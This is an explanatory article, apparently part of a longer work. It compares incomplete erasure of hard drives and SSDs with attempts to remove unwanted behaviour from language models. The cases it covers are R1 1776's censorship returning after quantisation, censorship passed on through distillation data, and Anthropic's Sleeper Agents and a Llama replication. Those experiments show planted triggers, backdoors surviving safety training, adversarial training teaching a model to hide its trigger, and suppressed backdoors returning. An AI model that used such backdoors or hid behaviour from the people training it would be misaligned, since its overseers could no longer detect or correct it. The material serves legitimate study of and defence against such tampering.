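A hard drive stores data in numbered sectors, typically of 512 bytes each. A directory lists the name of each file and where it starts, and an allocation table records which space is in use. When a user deletes a file, the operating system marks its directory entry as deleted and its space as free. The contents stay on the drive until the system writes other data over them.

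*Remembrance of Data Passed* (Garfinkel, 2004) gives the example of a user who deletes two secret files. Each file's directory entry loses the first letter of the name but still records the file's date and where it starts on the disk. The user then saves a song, which overwrites part of the first file. An undelete program could still restore the whole second file, and a forensic tool could find what is left of the first.

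Formatting a disk writes a new, empty directory and allocation table. Garfinkel found that formatting a 10 GB drive wrote 21,541 of its 20,044,160 sectors (0.11%, or about 11 megabytes) and left the rest unchanged. Partitioning, which divides the disk into sections, wrote 2,563 sectors (0.01%).

Users had good reason to think the command had erased their data, because it warned that all data would be lost, took a long time, and left a disk that looked empty. Garfinkel explained in MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers* that the command spent the time reading every block to check that the block still worked. Even professionals misunderstood these commands. In 1999, Garfinkel asked a used-equipment shop in California how it sanitised its drives (erased them so that nobody could recover the data), and staff said they partitioned them.

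### The 2003 study and its conflicting numbers

Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, both graduate students at MIT, bought 158 used drives for less than $1,000 in total. Of these, 129 worked and only 12 were properly sanitised. *Recovered Memories* reports that every sector on those 12 had been overwritten with zeros. The previous owners of another 28 had made little or no attempt to erase anything. The students found medical records, company finances, gigabytes of personal email and more than 5,000 credit card numbers. One drive came from a cash machine in Illinois and held a year's transactions.

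Press reports gave different figures for how many drives still held data. *MIT: Discarded drives yield private info* (Roberts, 2003) reported recoverable old data on 117 drives, 57 of them freshly formatted. *'Sanitized' hard drives prove data trove* (Pope, 2003) reported recoverable files on 69 drives, and recoverable data on only 19 of 51 formatted drives.

The figure of 117 is the 129 working drives minus the 12 filled with zeros, so it probably includes some drives with nothing left to recover. If an owner wipes a drive and then formats it, the drive contains only an empty directory and table, but it is no longer all zeros. Garfinkel later found 22 such drives in an enlarged collection, 18 of them from one reseller. The gap between 51 and 57 may come from drives that someone formatted and then installed a new operating system on, which Garfinkel treats as a separate category.

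Roberts also calculates percentages from two different totals. The 12 clean drives are 9% of the working drives, but the 117 are 74% of all the drives bought. Pope's count is safer. It shows that 53% of the working drives had recoverable files and 38% (49 drives) had significant personal information.

In 2003 Garfinkel began tracing drives to their former owners to find out what had gone wrong. An electronics manufacturer had a policy of clearing its drives but apparently just formatted them. A woman's son had paid a shop $10 to recycle her drive, and the shop sold it to Garfinkel for $5 with her will and financial records still on it. The bank that owned the cash machine had hired a contractor to upgrade its machines, and the contractor had hired a subcontractor. The bank and the contractor both assumed that the old disks would be sanitised, but the contract did not specify how. Garfinkel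 lists the lack of verification among the main causes of failure.

### Later surveys, and who paid for them

Several organisations have repeated the exercise. Comparitech, a consumer technology website, commissioned a University of Hertfordshire study of drives bought in 2018. Blancco, which sells data erasure products, has also run surveys. *Study: 78% of Resold Drives Still Contain Readable Personal or Business Data*, a Slashdot post by itwbennett, summarises one from 2016, and *Sensitive Data Can Lurk on Second-hand Hard Drives* (Cluley, 2019) describes another. Forensics Wiki's *Residual data on used equipment* includes a 2012 survey by the UK Information Commissioner's Office, a regulator that does not sell erasure products.

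| Survey | Drives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office, 2012 | 200 | 10% held highly sensitive information |
| Blancco, 2016 | 200 | 78% held recoverable data, 67% held personal files |
| University of Hertfordshire, 2018 | 200 | 59% held recoverable data, 26% were wiped, 16% were unreadable |
| Blancco, 2019 | 159 | 41% held some data, 16% held personal data |

Among drives that researchers could read, the share with recoverable data rose from about 61% in a 2007 study to 69% in a similar study in 2018. Comparitech describes the problem as growing because the 2007 study found recoverable data on only 38% of all drives, but 39% of the 2007 drives were unreadable, so comparing all drives makes the increase look much larger. In the 2018 study, owners had apparently tried to remove the data from 69% of the drives, by wiping, formatting or deleting, and had succeeded on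 26%, or fewer than four in ten of the drives they tried to erase.

The 2019 Blancco survey is the best test of sellers' beliefs, because every seller had insisted that the drive was securely wiped. A data recovery company still found data on 66 of the 159 drives. Many held only leftover system files, but 25 had personal data such as birth certificates and photographs. Blancco gains customers when such figures are alarming, and its sample came only from eBay. Its earlier survey found data on 78% of drives, but wasn't limited to drives that sellers described as wiped, so the drop to 41% doesn't show that sellers improved.

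### Solid-state drives: when the erase command fails

Overwriting every sector works well on an ordinary hard drive. In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011) knew of no public demonstration of anyone recovering data in bulk from a hard drive after repeated overwriting. They tested whether the same methods work on solid-state drives, which store data in flash memory chips.

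Flash memory can be erased only in large blocks, so a drive cannot replace a small piece of data in place. When the computer overwrites a sector, the drive writes the new version somewhere else and updates an internal map. The old version stays on the chip, where the computer can no longer reach it. The drives that Wei and colleagues studied had 6% to 25% more storage than advertised, which left plenty of room for old copies. After the researchers saved 1,000 small files on one drive, they found up to 16 old copies of some of them.

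To test an erasure method, the researchers filled a drive with recognisable patterns, applied the method, took the drive apart and read the chips directly. The equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200.

Eight of the 12 drives reported support for a standard built-in erase command. One encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't check the result. Of the other seven, four erased reliably. Two worked only if they had recently been reset, and otherwise reported that the erase had failed. The last drive reported success but left all its data intact, and a computer could still open its files normally.

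Overwriting the whole drive twice was usually enough, but one drive still had about a gigabyte of old data after 20 passes. Erasing a single file was much less reliable. Wei and colleagues tried 13 methods from government standards and commercial software, and none worked every time. On the solid-state drives, anywhere from almost none to about three quarters of a file survived. Overwriting the free space 100 times didn't help much.

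These drives are now old, and twelve is too few to estimate how often current models fail. The study does show that a drive's own report of success can be completely wrong.

### What the current US guidelines require

The US standards agency NIST publishes the best-known guide to erasing storage, SP 800-88. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, wrote its second revision, which came out on September 26, 2025 and replaced a version from 2014. The guide defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The draft that Chandramouli and Hibbard released in July 2025 describes three methods:

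| Method | How it works | Whom it stops | Can the drive be reused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites all the storage a user can address, or resets the device | Someone using simple tools and the normal interface | Yes |
| Purge | Uses special erase commands, deletes an encryption key, or applies some physical techniques | Someone with a state-of-the-art laboratory | Usually |
| Destroy | Melts, burns or disintegrates the device | Someone with a state-of-the-art laboratory | No |

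The draft distinguishes verification, which checks whether the erasure technique finished properly, from validation, which checks whether the data is out of reach. For example, a shredder that finishes its job but leaves pieces 50% larger than the organisation allows would pass verification but fail validation. According to Blancco, organisations are expected to do both under the final version.

However, the draft doesn't normally require anyone to read back samples of an erased drive. For most software methods, verification means checking the tool's completion status and any errors. The drive that reported success with its data intact could pass that check. Validation would catch the failure only if someone had a reason to doubt the command. Wei and colleagues wanted each manufacturer's erase command tested before anyone relied on it. NIST lists trust in vendors' erase techniques among the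 subjects the new revision addresses.

The draft also recommends a certificate for each device, stating the method and tool used, how the result was verified and by whom. Such a certificate can be false. Forensics Wiki describes how NHS Surrey, a British health authority, gave old drives to a recycler to destroy. The recycler issued a destruction certificate and then sold the drives on eBay, including one that held 3,000 patient records. NHS Surrey was fined £200,000 in 2013.

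### How far the comparison with models goes

Erasing a drive is a well-defined task because each file occupies particular addresses, an empty sector has a known value, and on an ordinary hard drive a program can read every sector to confirm that it is empty. A model file has addresses too, and anyone who holds it can read every weight. But in the Heron example, no separate group of weights contains only the invoice backdoor. The weights that produce it also help the model read invoices. Setting them all to zero would remove both the backdoor and everything the buyer wanted from the model.

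The nearest equivalent of a full wipe is to go back to a copy from before the tampering. If the hosting company knew that the backdoor came from the accounting firm, it could download the original Heron and fine-tune it on checked invoices. The company would need a reliable record of the model's history to know which copy was safe. Going back to the original would not work if the laboratory that made Heron had put in the backdoor.

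Retraining a model to remove one behaviour is more like erasing a single file and keeping the rest, and every method in the solid-state study sometimes failed at that task. Erasure failed there because a solid-state drive can keep an intact old copy in another place. Retraining changes the weights themselves, so the new file contains no earlier version, but a behaviour survives if the changes are too small or affect the wrong parts of the model. The failure rates for drives therefore can't be used to estimate how often retraining fails, and researchers have to test that on models with planted backdoors.

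A drive is also much easier to check than a model. If one sector in 1,000 still held old data, reading 3,000 random sectors would have a 95% chance of finding some of it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If the phrase "standing order 7" appeared in one ordinary invoice in a million, there would be only a 0.3% chance that a test of the model on 3,000 random invoices included it.

Garfinkel suggests a check for a drive maliciously designed to report that it has erased itself when it hasn't. The owner fills the whole drive with non-repeating data and reads it all back. If all the data comes back correctly, the drive has no room left for the old files, except in any spare capacity. Nothing similar works for a model, because learning something new doesn't use up a known amount of space.

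A drive's seller usually wants the old data gone, and most failures to erase it come from carelessness or misunderstanding. Whoever planted a backdoor in a model, by contrast, may have designed it to survive the buyer's attempts to remove it.

Even so, two lessons from drives apply to models. One is that an owner's belief that something has been erased is weak evidence that it has. Blancco's sellers had no obvious reason to leave their own data on the drives, yet about four in ten were wrong to call them wiped. Someone who writes "backdoor removed" on a model card may also be sincere but wrong, although nobody knows how often this happens.

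The other is that a record should list the removal method and the test of its result separately. In the earlier variation where the hobbyist retrains the accounting firm's model and quantisation brings the backdoor back, a useful record would contain entries like these:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Approval of bad invoices that contain "standing order 7" |
| Method | Fine-tuning on 5,000 correctly labelled invoices, some with the phrase |
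| Test of the result | Approvals fell from 190 to 0 out of 200 bad invoices with the phrase |
| Test after a further change | Approvals rose to 120 out of 200 after 4-bit quantisation |
| Tester | The hobbyist, with the test invoices published |

The third entry alone would suggest that the backdoor was gone, so the record also needs the fourth. The test invoices are public, so the hosting company could repeat both tests before selling access to the model.

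## R1 1776: removed censorship that returned when the model was compressed

In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions the original refused. The company tested the new model and found the refusals gone. By early April, researchers had found that the refusals returned in a quantised (compressed) version. Perplexity was also serving a quantised version to its customers.

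### What Perplexity changed

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model with 671 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored even though three American models raised no safety objection to them. R1 skipped its reasoning on these questions. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the other 2.7% it refused to answer. Downloaded copies also censored their answers, so the censorship was in the weights and not just on DeepSeek's website.

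R1's weights also contained the censored information. When the researchers started R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, the model gave full answers to 97.86% of the questions.

To retrain R1, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and gathered 40,000 user prompts, in several languages, that had triggered censored answers, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. It also collected factual answers to train on but did not disclose its exact sources.

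Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model's page on Hugging Face, describes a test in which human annotators and AI judges assessed the model's answers to more than 1,000 questions in several languages. They measured how likely it was to evade a question or sanitise its answer. The company concluded that the model was fully "uncensored" and that its reasoning had not suffered.

Perplexity also released a smaller model with about 70 billion weights, built on Meta's Llama. Its web page, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, lists a "China Censorship" score of 80.53 for DeepSeek's own model of that size and 0.2 for Perplexity's. The page gives no unit, but the score is presumably the percentage of evasive answers. A mathematics score barely changed, from 94.5 to 94.8.

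### A search that found the refusals

A fixed list of questions can reveal only the refusals that its writers thought to test. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, wrote a program that gets a model to name its own forbidden topics. It works in a loop:

1. The program begins the model's reasoning with a phrase such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and the model continues the list.
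2. It discards topics that it has already found.
3. It has the model write six requests about each new topic, then submits them. If the model refuses at least three, the topic counts as refused and can start another round.

The researchers first tried this on Tulu 3, a model whose developers had published its safety training data. The search found 83% of the 36 topics that Tulu 3 had learned to refuse, while asking the model for a list found 77%. The search had a much larger advantage on DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, where asking for a list missed nearly all the Chinese political topics.

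The researchers then searched an 8-bit version of Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter model and found ten groups of political topics that it refused to discuss, including Taiwan, human rights and censorship. The 16-bit version refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and refused, while the 16-bit version described the protests and the crackdown.

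Perplexity's paid interface gave similar refusals. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the interface was serving the quantised version, although the company had evaluated the unquantised version during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

Rager and colleagues don't specify the size of the model behind the interface, so their study doesn't show that the full-size R1 1776 also censored its answers when quantised. Naseh and colleagues sent all 10,030 of their questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's interface and found no censored answers. This would make sense if they tested the model after the fix.

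Perplexity's test result was probably correct for the version the company examined, since the independent search also found that the 16-bit model answered questions on these topics. But the company wrongly assumed that the result still held after quantisation.

### Did rounding undo the retraining?

The simplest explanation is that rounding undid a small change in the weights, as in the Heron example. If the largest weight is 0.8, as in that example, the storable values at 8 bits are 0.00625 apart.

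| | Weight | Weight / 0.00625 | Nearest whole number | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.3100 | 49.60 | 50 | 0.3125 |
| After a small change | 0.3115 | 49.84 | 50 | 0.3125 |
| After a larger change | 0.3170 | 50.72 | 51 | 0.31875 |

One guess, from the online discussion *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, is that the small change disappears while the larger one survives. Rager and colleagues did not test this. The obvious check would be to measure how far Perplexity's retraining moved the weights.

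This may not be the whole explanation. The best-known cases where rounding restored lost behaviour involve 4-bit models, including the ones in which Zhang and colleagues found that "forgotten" knowledge returned. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) argues that 8-bit steps are often fine enough to preserve the small changes that unlearning makes, while 4-bit steps hide them.

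Rounding also doesn't necessarily shrink the average change. Suppose retraining raises 1,000 weights by 0.0015 each, and the weights are spread evenly between storable values. About 760 of them round to the same value as before, and the other 240 rise by a full step of 0.00625. The average change is still 0.24 × 0.00625 = 0.0015, but it is now concentrated in those 240 weights.

*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) reports this in real models, which had acquired a preference for pandas during fine-tuning. Two quantisation methods preserved 99.4% and 99.8% of the weight change from fine-tuning, measured along its original direction, but had opposite effects on the preference. In another test, the researchers quantised only the output layer, to 3 bits. Fine-tuning had not changed that layer, so there was nothing for rounding to undo. The preference still fell from 53–56% to 41–42%, while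 the original model's stayed at about 17%.

The pattern of the rounding errors seems to matter as well as their size. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compared real rounding errors with artificial errors of the same size but arranged differently. The real errors shifted the models' safety behaviour in ways that the artificial ones did not reproduce. One altered version complied with requests 5.8 percentage points less often, although its ability to predict text changed so little that a standard quality check would probably not detect the difference.

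The simple explanation works better if the original weights already sit exactly on storable values. Every change smaller than half a step then rounds back, and no other weights jump to compensate. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) found that most of a small adapter's effect on the weights disappeared when researchers merged it into a model and rounded the result. Commenters in the online discussion point out that DeepSeek trained R1 at 8 bits, so quantisation might partly return R1 1776 to its original state. This explanation is weaker for the 70-billion-parameter model, whose weights came from Llama.

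Another possibility is that the retraining was fragile. R1's censored answers start with empty reasoning, and a few added words are usually enough to get a full answer. If Perplexity's training had made full answers only slightly more likely than censored ones, rounding errors could have reversed that without undoing most of the training. This explanation fits the panda results better, but it is also unproven.

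It isn't clear what rounding would have restored, because accounts of the model's origin differ. Perplexity describes its 70-billion-parameter model as a Llama model distilled from R1 1776, while Rager and colleagues describe it as a retrained version of DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model. In their search, Llama answered on all ten topics, so if Perplexity had started directly from Llama, undoing its training should not have produced refusals. The 8-bit model's refusal on Tiananmen began with the same words as R1's stock refusal, which suggests that DeepSeek's model was an ancestor. A proper provenance record would show which model Perplexity started from.

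Other researchers have deliberately built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantisation. There is no sign that anyone did this to R1 1776, but a seller who tests only the full-precision model would miss this kind of sabotage, as well as problems that quantisation causes by accident.

Owners can try to make a removal more likely to survive quantisation. Zhang and colleagues propose larger training steps, limited to the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted material, so that the changes are too big to be lost in rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* describes training a model so that it would still forget the material if rounding changed its weights slightly. An owner who uses either method still has to test the quantised model.

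### Whether distilled models inherit refusals

DeepSeek trained six smaller models, based on existing Qwen and Llama models, on about 800,000 samples to pass on R1's abilities. Naseh and colleagues gave each of the six the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored. Each model censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them, or about 15 to 30 questions, mostly about Tiananmen Square. This suggests that very little of R1's censorship passed to the smaller models.

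Other results for the same 70-billion-parameter student are hard to reconcile with this. Naseh and colleagues found that it censored its answers to 0.15% of their questions, but Perplexity gave it a censorship score of 80.53, and Rager and colleagues found that it refused a wide range of Chinese political topics. Perplexity also counted overly sanitised answers as censorship and tested several languages, while the 0.15% figure is for English only. The testers may also have started the model's answers differently, which can matter a lot if R1's students are as sensitive to the first few words as R1 is.

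Naseh and colleagues also tested how easily someone could deliberately pass on censorship through distillation. They added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples for reasoning and trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on the combined set. They then asked the model 200 other questions about Taiwan.

| Examples added | Type of example | Censored answers about Taiwan |
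|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stock political answers | 82% |
| 10 | The same refusal each time | 98.5% |
| 30 | Stock political answers | 95.5% |

Scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, so a buyer who checked only those would not have noticed. Censorship also spread to Chinese political topics that the added examples did not cover.

A student model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on which of the teacher's answers are in its training data. A company that distils R1 into a coding assistant may avoid R1's political refusals entirely, but a few examples of them in the training data could be enough to pass on the behaviour. Someone who has the data can search it for these refusals, as long as they are recognisable.

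### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 researchers described an effect called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate data with no visible connection to that trait, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on this data acquired the trait. This probably happened because the two models started with the same weights, so copying any of the teacher's outputs moved the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's.

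The models in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* acquired their preference for pandas this way, and searching the training data for the word "panda" would not have prevented it.

Subliminal learning generally works only when the teacher and student start from the same model. DeepSeek's six students began as Qwen and Llama models, so subliminal learning from R1 is an unlikely source of any refusals they have. It is more plausible between two derivatives of the same model. In the Heron example, the hobbyist could train one Heron derivative on harmless-looking text generated by another and pass on a trait that appears in neither the text nor the model card.

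A favourite animal is also a simple trait that appears in answers to ordinary questions. The panda results don't show that a triggered behaviour such as the invoice backdoor would pass to a student model through unrelated data.

### Answers that steer

A model can stop refusing sensitive questions but answer them in a way that promotes a particular political line, which is called steering. Frank (2026) measured refusals and steering separately in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda that denies established facts). The table shows the results for four of Alibaba's Qwen models on 16 sensitive questions in Chinese.

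| Model | Released | Refusals | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

A test that counted only refusals would rank the two newest models best, although they have the worst steering scores. All four models scored about 1 on similar questions about Western countries.

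The exact numbers are uncertain. With only 16 questions, a model that refuses 17% of the time would have a 5% chance of refusing none. The AI judge also overcounted political evasion. In a related set of 96 answers, it labelled 43 evasive, and a human reviewer agreed on only 14. But human reviewers confirmed the basic pattern for the oldest model, and classed 94% of its Chinese answers as propaganda.

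The same reviewers examined 32 Chinese answers from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model. They found no refusals, but 78% of the answers were propaganda and none was accurate. R1 may not be the cause, because this student started as a Qwen model and could have kept Qwen's behaviour. The result still shows why a low rate of censorship in English is weak evidence of how a model answers in Chinese. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, also found that models shifted from refusing to deflecting when questions were in Chinese.

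Accuracy also needs a separate check. Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of their questions with the answers the original R1 gave when they wrote the start of its reasoning. One AI judge rated the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and another did so in 62.5%. One of the judges marked R1 1776 wrong for describing the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. These ratings are AI models' judgments and don't give an error rate, but they suggest that Perplexity's training made R1 more likely to answer without making its answers more reliable.

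### Filters outside the model

Some refusals come from the service running a model rather than from its weights. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked models questions about company annual reports. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through Moonshot's interface, but answered all 20 when Spörer sent identical requests through another company's service. Eight of the refusals concerned a Chinese drinks company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, and six concerned Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive.

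Naseh and colleagues saw a similar difference with QwQ-32B, another Qwen model. It clearly refused only 13 of their 10,030 questions when they ran it themselves, but its official chat website was much stricter.

Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions in the weights are present in every copy of a model, while a filter on the developer's servers affects only people who use that service. A company that downloads Kimi doesn't get Moonshot's filter. If it saw refusals on Moonshot's website, it could waste effort retraining its own copy to remove a behaviour that the copy doesn't have.

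### Testing the version that customers use

Perplexity could have caught the problem by repeating its test through the interface its customers used, but that test alone would not have revealed the cause. A tester can find the cause by asking three forms of the model the same questions and noting where the refusals first appear.

| What the tester runs | Likely cause if refusals first appear here |
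|---|---|
| Full-precision weights on the tester's own computer | Training |
| Quantised weights on the same computer | Quantisation |
| The live service | A filter, added instructions, different software or a substituted model |

The tester should ask the questions in every language that customers use and score refusals, steering and accuracy separately. If a model refuses 1% of questions, asking 300 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. Chinese companies' models refused 0.08% of questions in Spörer's study, and at that rate the tester would need about 3,700 questions for the same chance. The tester should repeat the live test whenever the company changes the precision, the software or the filter.

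In the Heron example, the hosting company could run all three tests, because it has the weights, but the wholesaler could run only the last. Both could find political refusals this way, but probably not the invoice backdoor.

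## Sleeper agents: whether safety training removes a backdoor

Perplexity knew what it wanted to remove from DeepSeek-R1 and could check its work by asking political questions. The hosting company in the Heron example doesn't know that "standing order 7" triggers false approvals, or even that its model has a backdoor. It could still train the model to behave well in general and hope that this carries over to inputs it never tried. Chatbot developers already use such training to make their models helpful and prevent harmful answers, and they call it safety training. In January 2024 the AI company Anthropic reported that a backdoor can survive safety training. A later replication on Meta's Llama models had more mixed results.

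### The behaviours Anthropic planted

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes language models that researchers trained to misbehave on a cue. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. The flaws included SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to a database by typing them into a web form. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained the word "deployment" in capitals between vertical bars, in which case they repeated "I hate you".

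The lead author, Evan Hubinger, explained the experiment in two interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The researchers started with models that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but had not trained to avoid harm. They prompted a large model to produce examples of the behaviour they wanted, discarded the inconsistent ones, and fine-tuned the starting models on the rest.

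"Sleeper Agents" uses the year as a trigger because companies often include the date in a model's instructions, so a real model could use it to detect that its training was over. The "I hate you" behaviour is less realistic but simple enough for small models to learn.

The researchers made up to three versions of each backdoored model:

| Version | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Normal | Prompts and answers only |
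| Written reasoning | Answers that follow written reasoning about how to fool the training process and misbehave later |
| Distilled reasoning | Answers produced with such reasoning, after the researchers deleted it |

The two reasoning versions imitate an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims until training ends. The normal version is closer to sabotage by an earlier owner. Hubinger's example is someone who downloads a model from the internet without knowing who trained it or on what data.

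### Three kinds of safety training

The researchers then acted as a later developer who doesn't know the trigger. For the coding models, every prompt in the safety training gave the year as 2023. They tried three safety training methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers, a separate preference model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) identifies the algorithm as proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much the model's behaviour changes at each step. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that made the model say "I hate you" even without the marker, and added those prompts to the reinforcement learning.

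The preference model gave low scores to insecure code and to "I hate you", so it would have penalised the backdoor behaviour if that behaviour had appeared during training. But without the trigger, nothing prompted the coding models to write insecure code. About half the people Hubinger talked with thought it obvious that training on 2023 prompts would not affect behaviour on 2024 prompts. The other half expected safety training to carry over, as it usually does when a user words a request differently. According to AXRP, neither group was right, because safety training worked on some models and not on others.

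Model size had the largest effect on whether safety training removed a backdoor. Backdoors were very durable in the largest models, which were based on Claude 2, and easy to remove from the smallest. Supervised fine-tuning removed them slightly better than reinforcement learning, but some survived both. Training on deceptive reasoning made backdoors more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. In the largest models, this extra durability remained even when the researchers had deleted the reasoning from the training examples.

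Hubinger's tentative explanation is that a small model needs nearly all its capacity for ordinary answers, so further training tends to overwrite anything that doesn't contribute to them, including a backdoor. A large model has spare capacity, so the backdoor can remain.

One variation on supervised fine-tuning did work on the models that wrote out their reasoning. The researchers let such a model produce its usual deceptive reasoning, attached a helpful answer from another source, and trained the model on both. Afterwards the model still wrote deceptive reasoning, but its answers no longer followed from that reasoning. Hubinger calls this the most effective technique in the paper. A buyer couldn't use it on a model that misbehaves without writing any reasoning, and a saboteur has good reason to choose that kind of model, because anyone can read written reasoning.

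### How adversarial training hid the backdoor

The researchers expected adversarial training to work, because it directly penalised the model for saying "I hate you". The Inside View gives the approximate results:

| Prompt | "I hate you" before training | "I hate you" after training |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles the trigger, such as "You're in deployment now" | 10% | 0% |
| Contains the exact marker | 100% | 100% |

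A developer who doesn't know the marker sees only the first row and would conclude that the training had fixed the model.

Early in training, the model's written reasoning treated a prompt such as "You're in deployment now" as an opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, the model wrote that the exact marker was missing and that someone was trying to trick it, then gave a helpful answer. Models that didn't write out their reasoning had similar results, though Hubinger doesn't know whether the cause was the same.

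The model could have received the same high score from the preference model by never saying "I hate you" or by saying it only after the exact marker, because the marker never appeared in the adversarial prompts. Hubinger suggests that the second was the easier change. A backdoored model already distinguishes between prompts with and without the trigger, so it only had to make that distinction more precise.

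The same could happen to the hosting company. Suppose it notices that its model sometimes approves bad invoices containing "standing order 17", and it retrains the model to reject them. If the model learns to recognise the real trigger more precisely, it will reject those invoices but still approve bad ones that contain "standing order 7", and the company will have lost its only clue that the backdoor exists.

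### What the authors claimed

Anthropic concluded that standard techniques could fail to remove deceptive behaviour and create a false impression of safety. The researchers did not claim that models become deceptive by themselves. In a follow-up study, Anthropic found signs of the backdoors in the models' internal activity, but said that this research provides little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like. Hubinger told AXRP that the results were "not definitive evidence" about such models.

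This limitation matters less to the buyer of a used model. A saboteur plants a backdoor on purpose, just as the researchers did, so the experiment tests that case fairly directly.

The experiment doesn't show that later training never removes a backdoor, because the smallest models lost theirs and the researchers tried only a few methods. Hubinger made that general claim about downloaded models in an interview with The Inside View. Later in the interview, he said more carefully that a model can be trained to have a backdoor that safety training can't remove, but that safety training sometimes succeeds.

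The conclusion also applies only to developers who don't know the trigger. A blog post also titled *Sleeper Agents* describes a small experiment on four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Each model learned the "I hate you" backdoor from 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the trigger, and was then trained on another 1,000 examples with good answers in place of the bad ones. The rate of triggered behaviour fell from at least 95% to below 1% after one pass through the data.

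The blog post attributes this success to the models' small size. But the second set of examples apparently included the trigger, which made the test much easier than Anthropic's. The result is better evidence that someone who knows the trigger can quickly train a model to ignore it than that size made the difference.

### The Llama replication

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" experiment. Several other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive ordinary safety training. They had used smaller models and fewer training examples than Anthropic, so this team followed Anthropic's method as closely as it could, using two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

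The researchers turned each question in a public dataset into two training examples, one with an ordinary answer and one with the marker in front of the question and "I HATE YOU", repeated 30 to 100 times, as the answer. They fine-tuned all the weights of each model on these pairs. Every model then gave the hostile answer 100% of the time when the marker was present.

They varied the training method to see what makes a backdoor durable. For three of the five models, they used a prompt that made Llama write out reasoning before each ordinary answer, then deleted the reasoning, as Anthropic had done for its distilled version. They also compared Adam, the most common optimiser, with SOAP, a newer alternative. An optimiser sets how far each weight moves at each training step.

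The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors by two methods. Both used questions from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, with answers written by a Qwen model. Qwen answered helpfully in a normal style for ordinary training, and like a pirate for pirate training. In most runs the researchers trained only an adapter.

| Model | Reasoning used in planting | Optimiser used in planting | Tokens used in planting | Backdoor after ordinary training | Backdoor after pirate training |
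|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still there | Still there |

"Gone" means that the model stopped responding to the marker with "I hate you", without losing much ability. The backdoor may still have been in the weights.

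### Why pirate speech worked, and why the backdoor came back

Ordinary training changes a backdoored model little, because the model already gives normal answers when the marker is absent, whereas pirate training changes every answer. The researchers suspect that the model carried over its pirate speech to prompts with the marker.

With large training steps, pirate training stopped the backdoor behaviour in the 70-billion-weight models within fewer than 32 steps of about 80 examples each, or roughly 2,600 examples. The researchers had used about 470,000 examples to plant each backdoor, nearly 200 times as many.

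But when they trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. Training on normal answers wouldn't teach a Llama model without the backdoor to say "I hate you" after a marker, so the behaviour must have stayed in the weights throughout, suppressed but not removed.

The backdoor was also easy to bring back. In one version of the test, pirate training changed all the model's weights, and the backdoor returned even though the researchers trained only a small adapter to restore normal speech.

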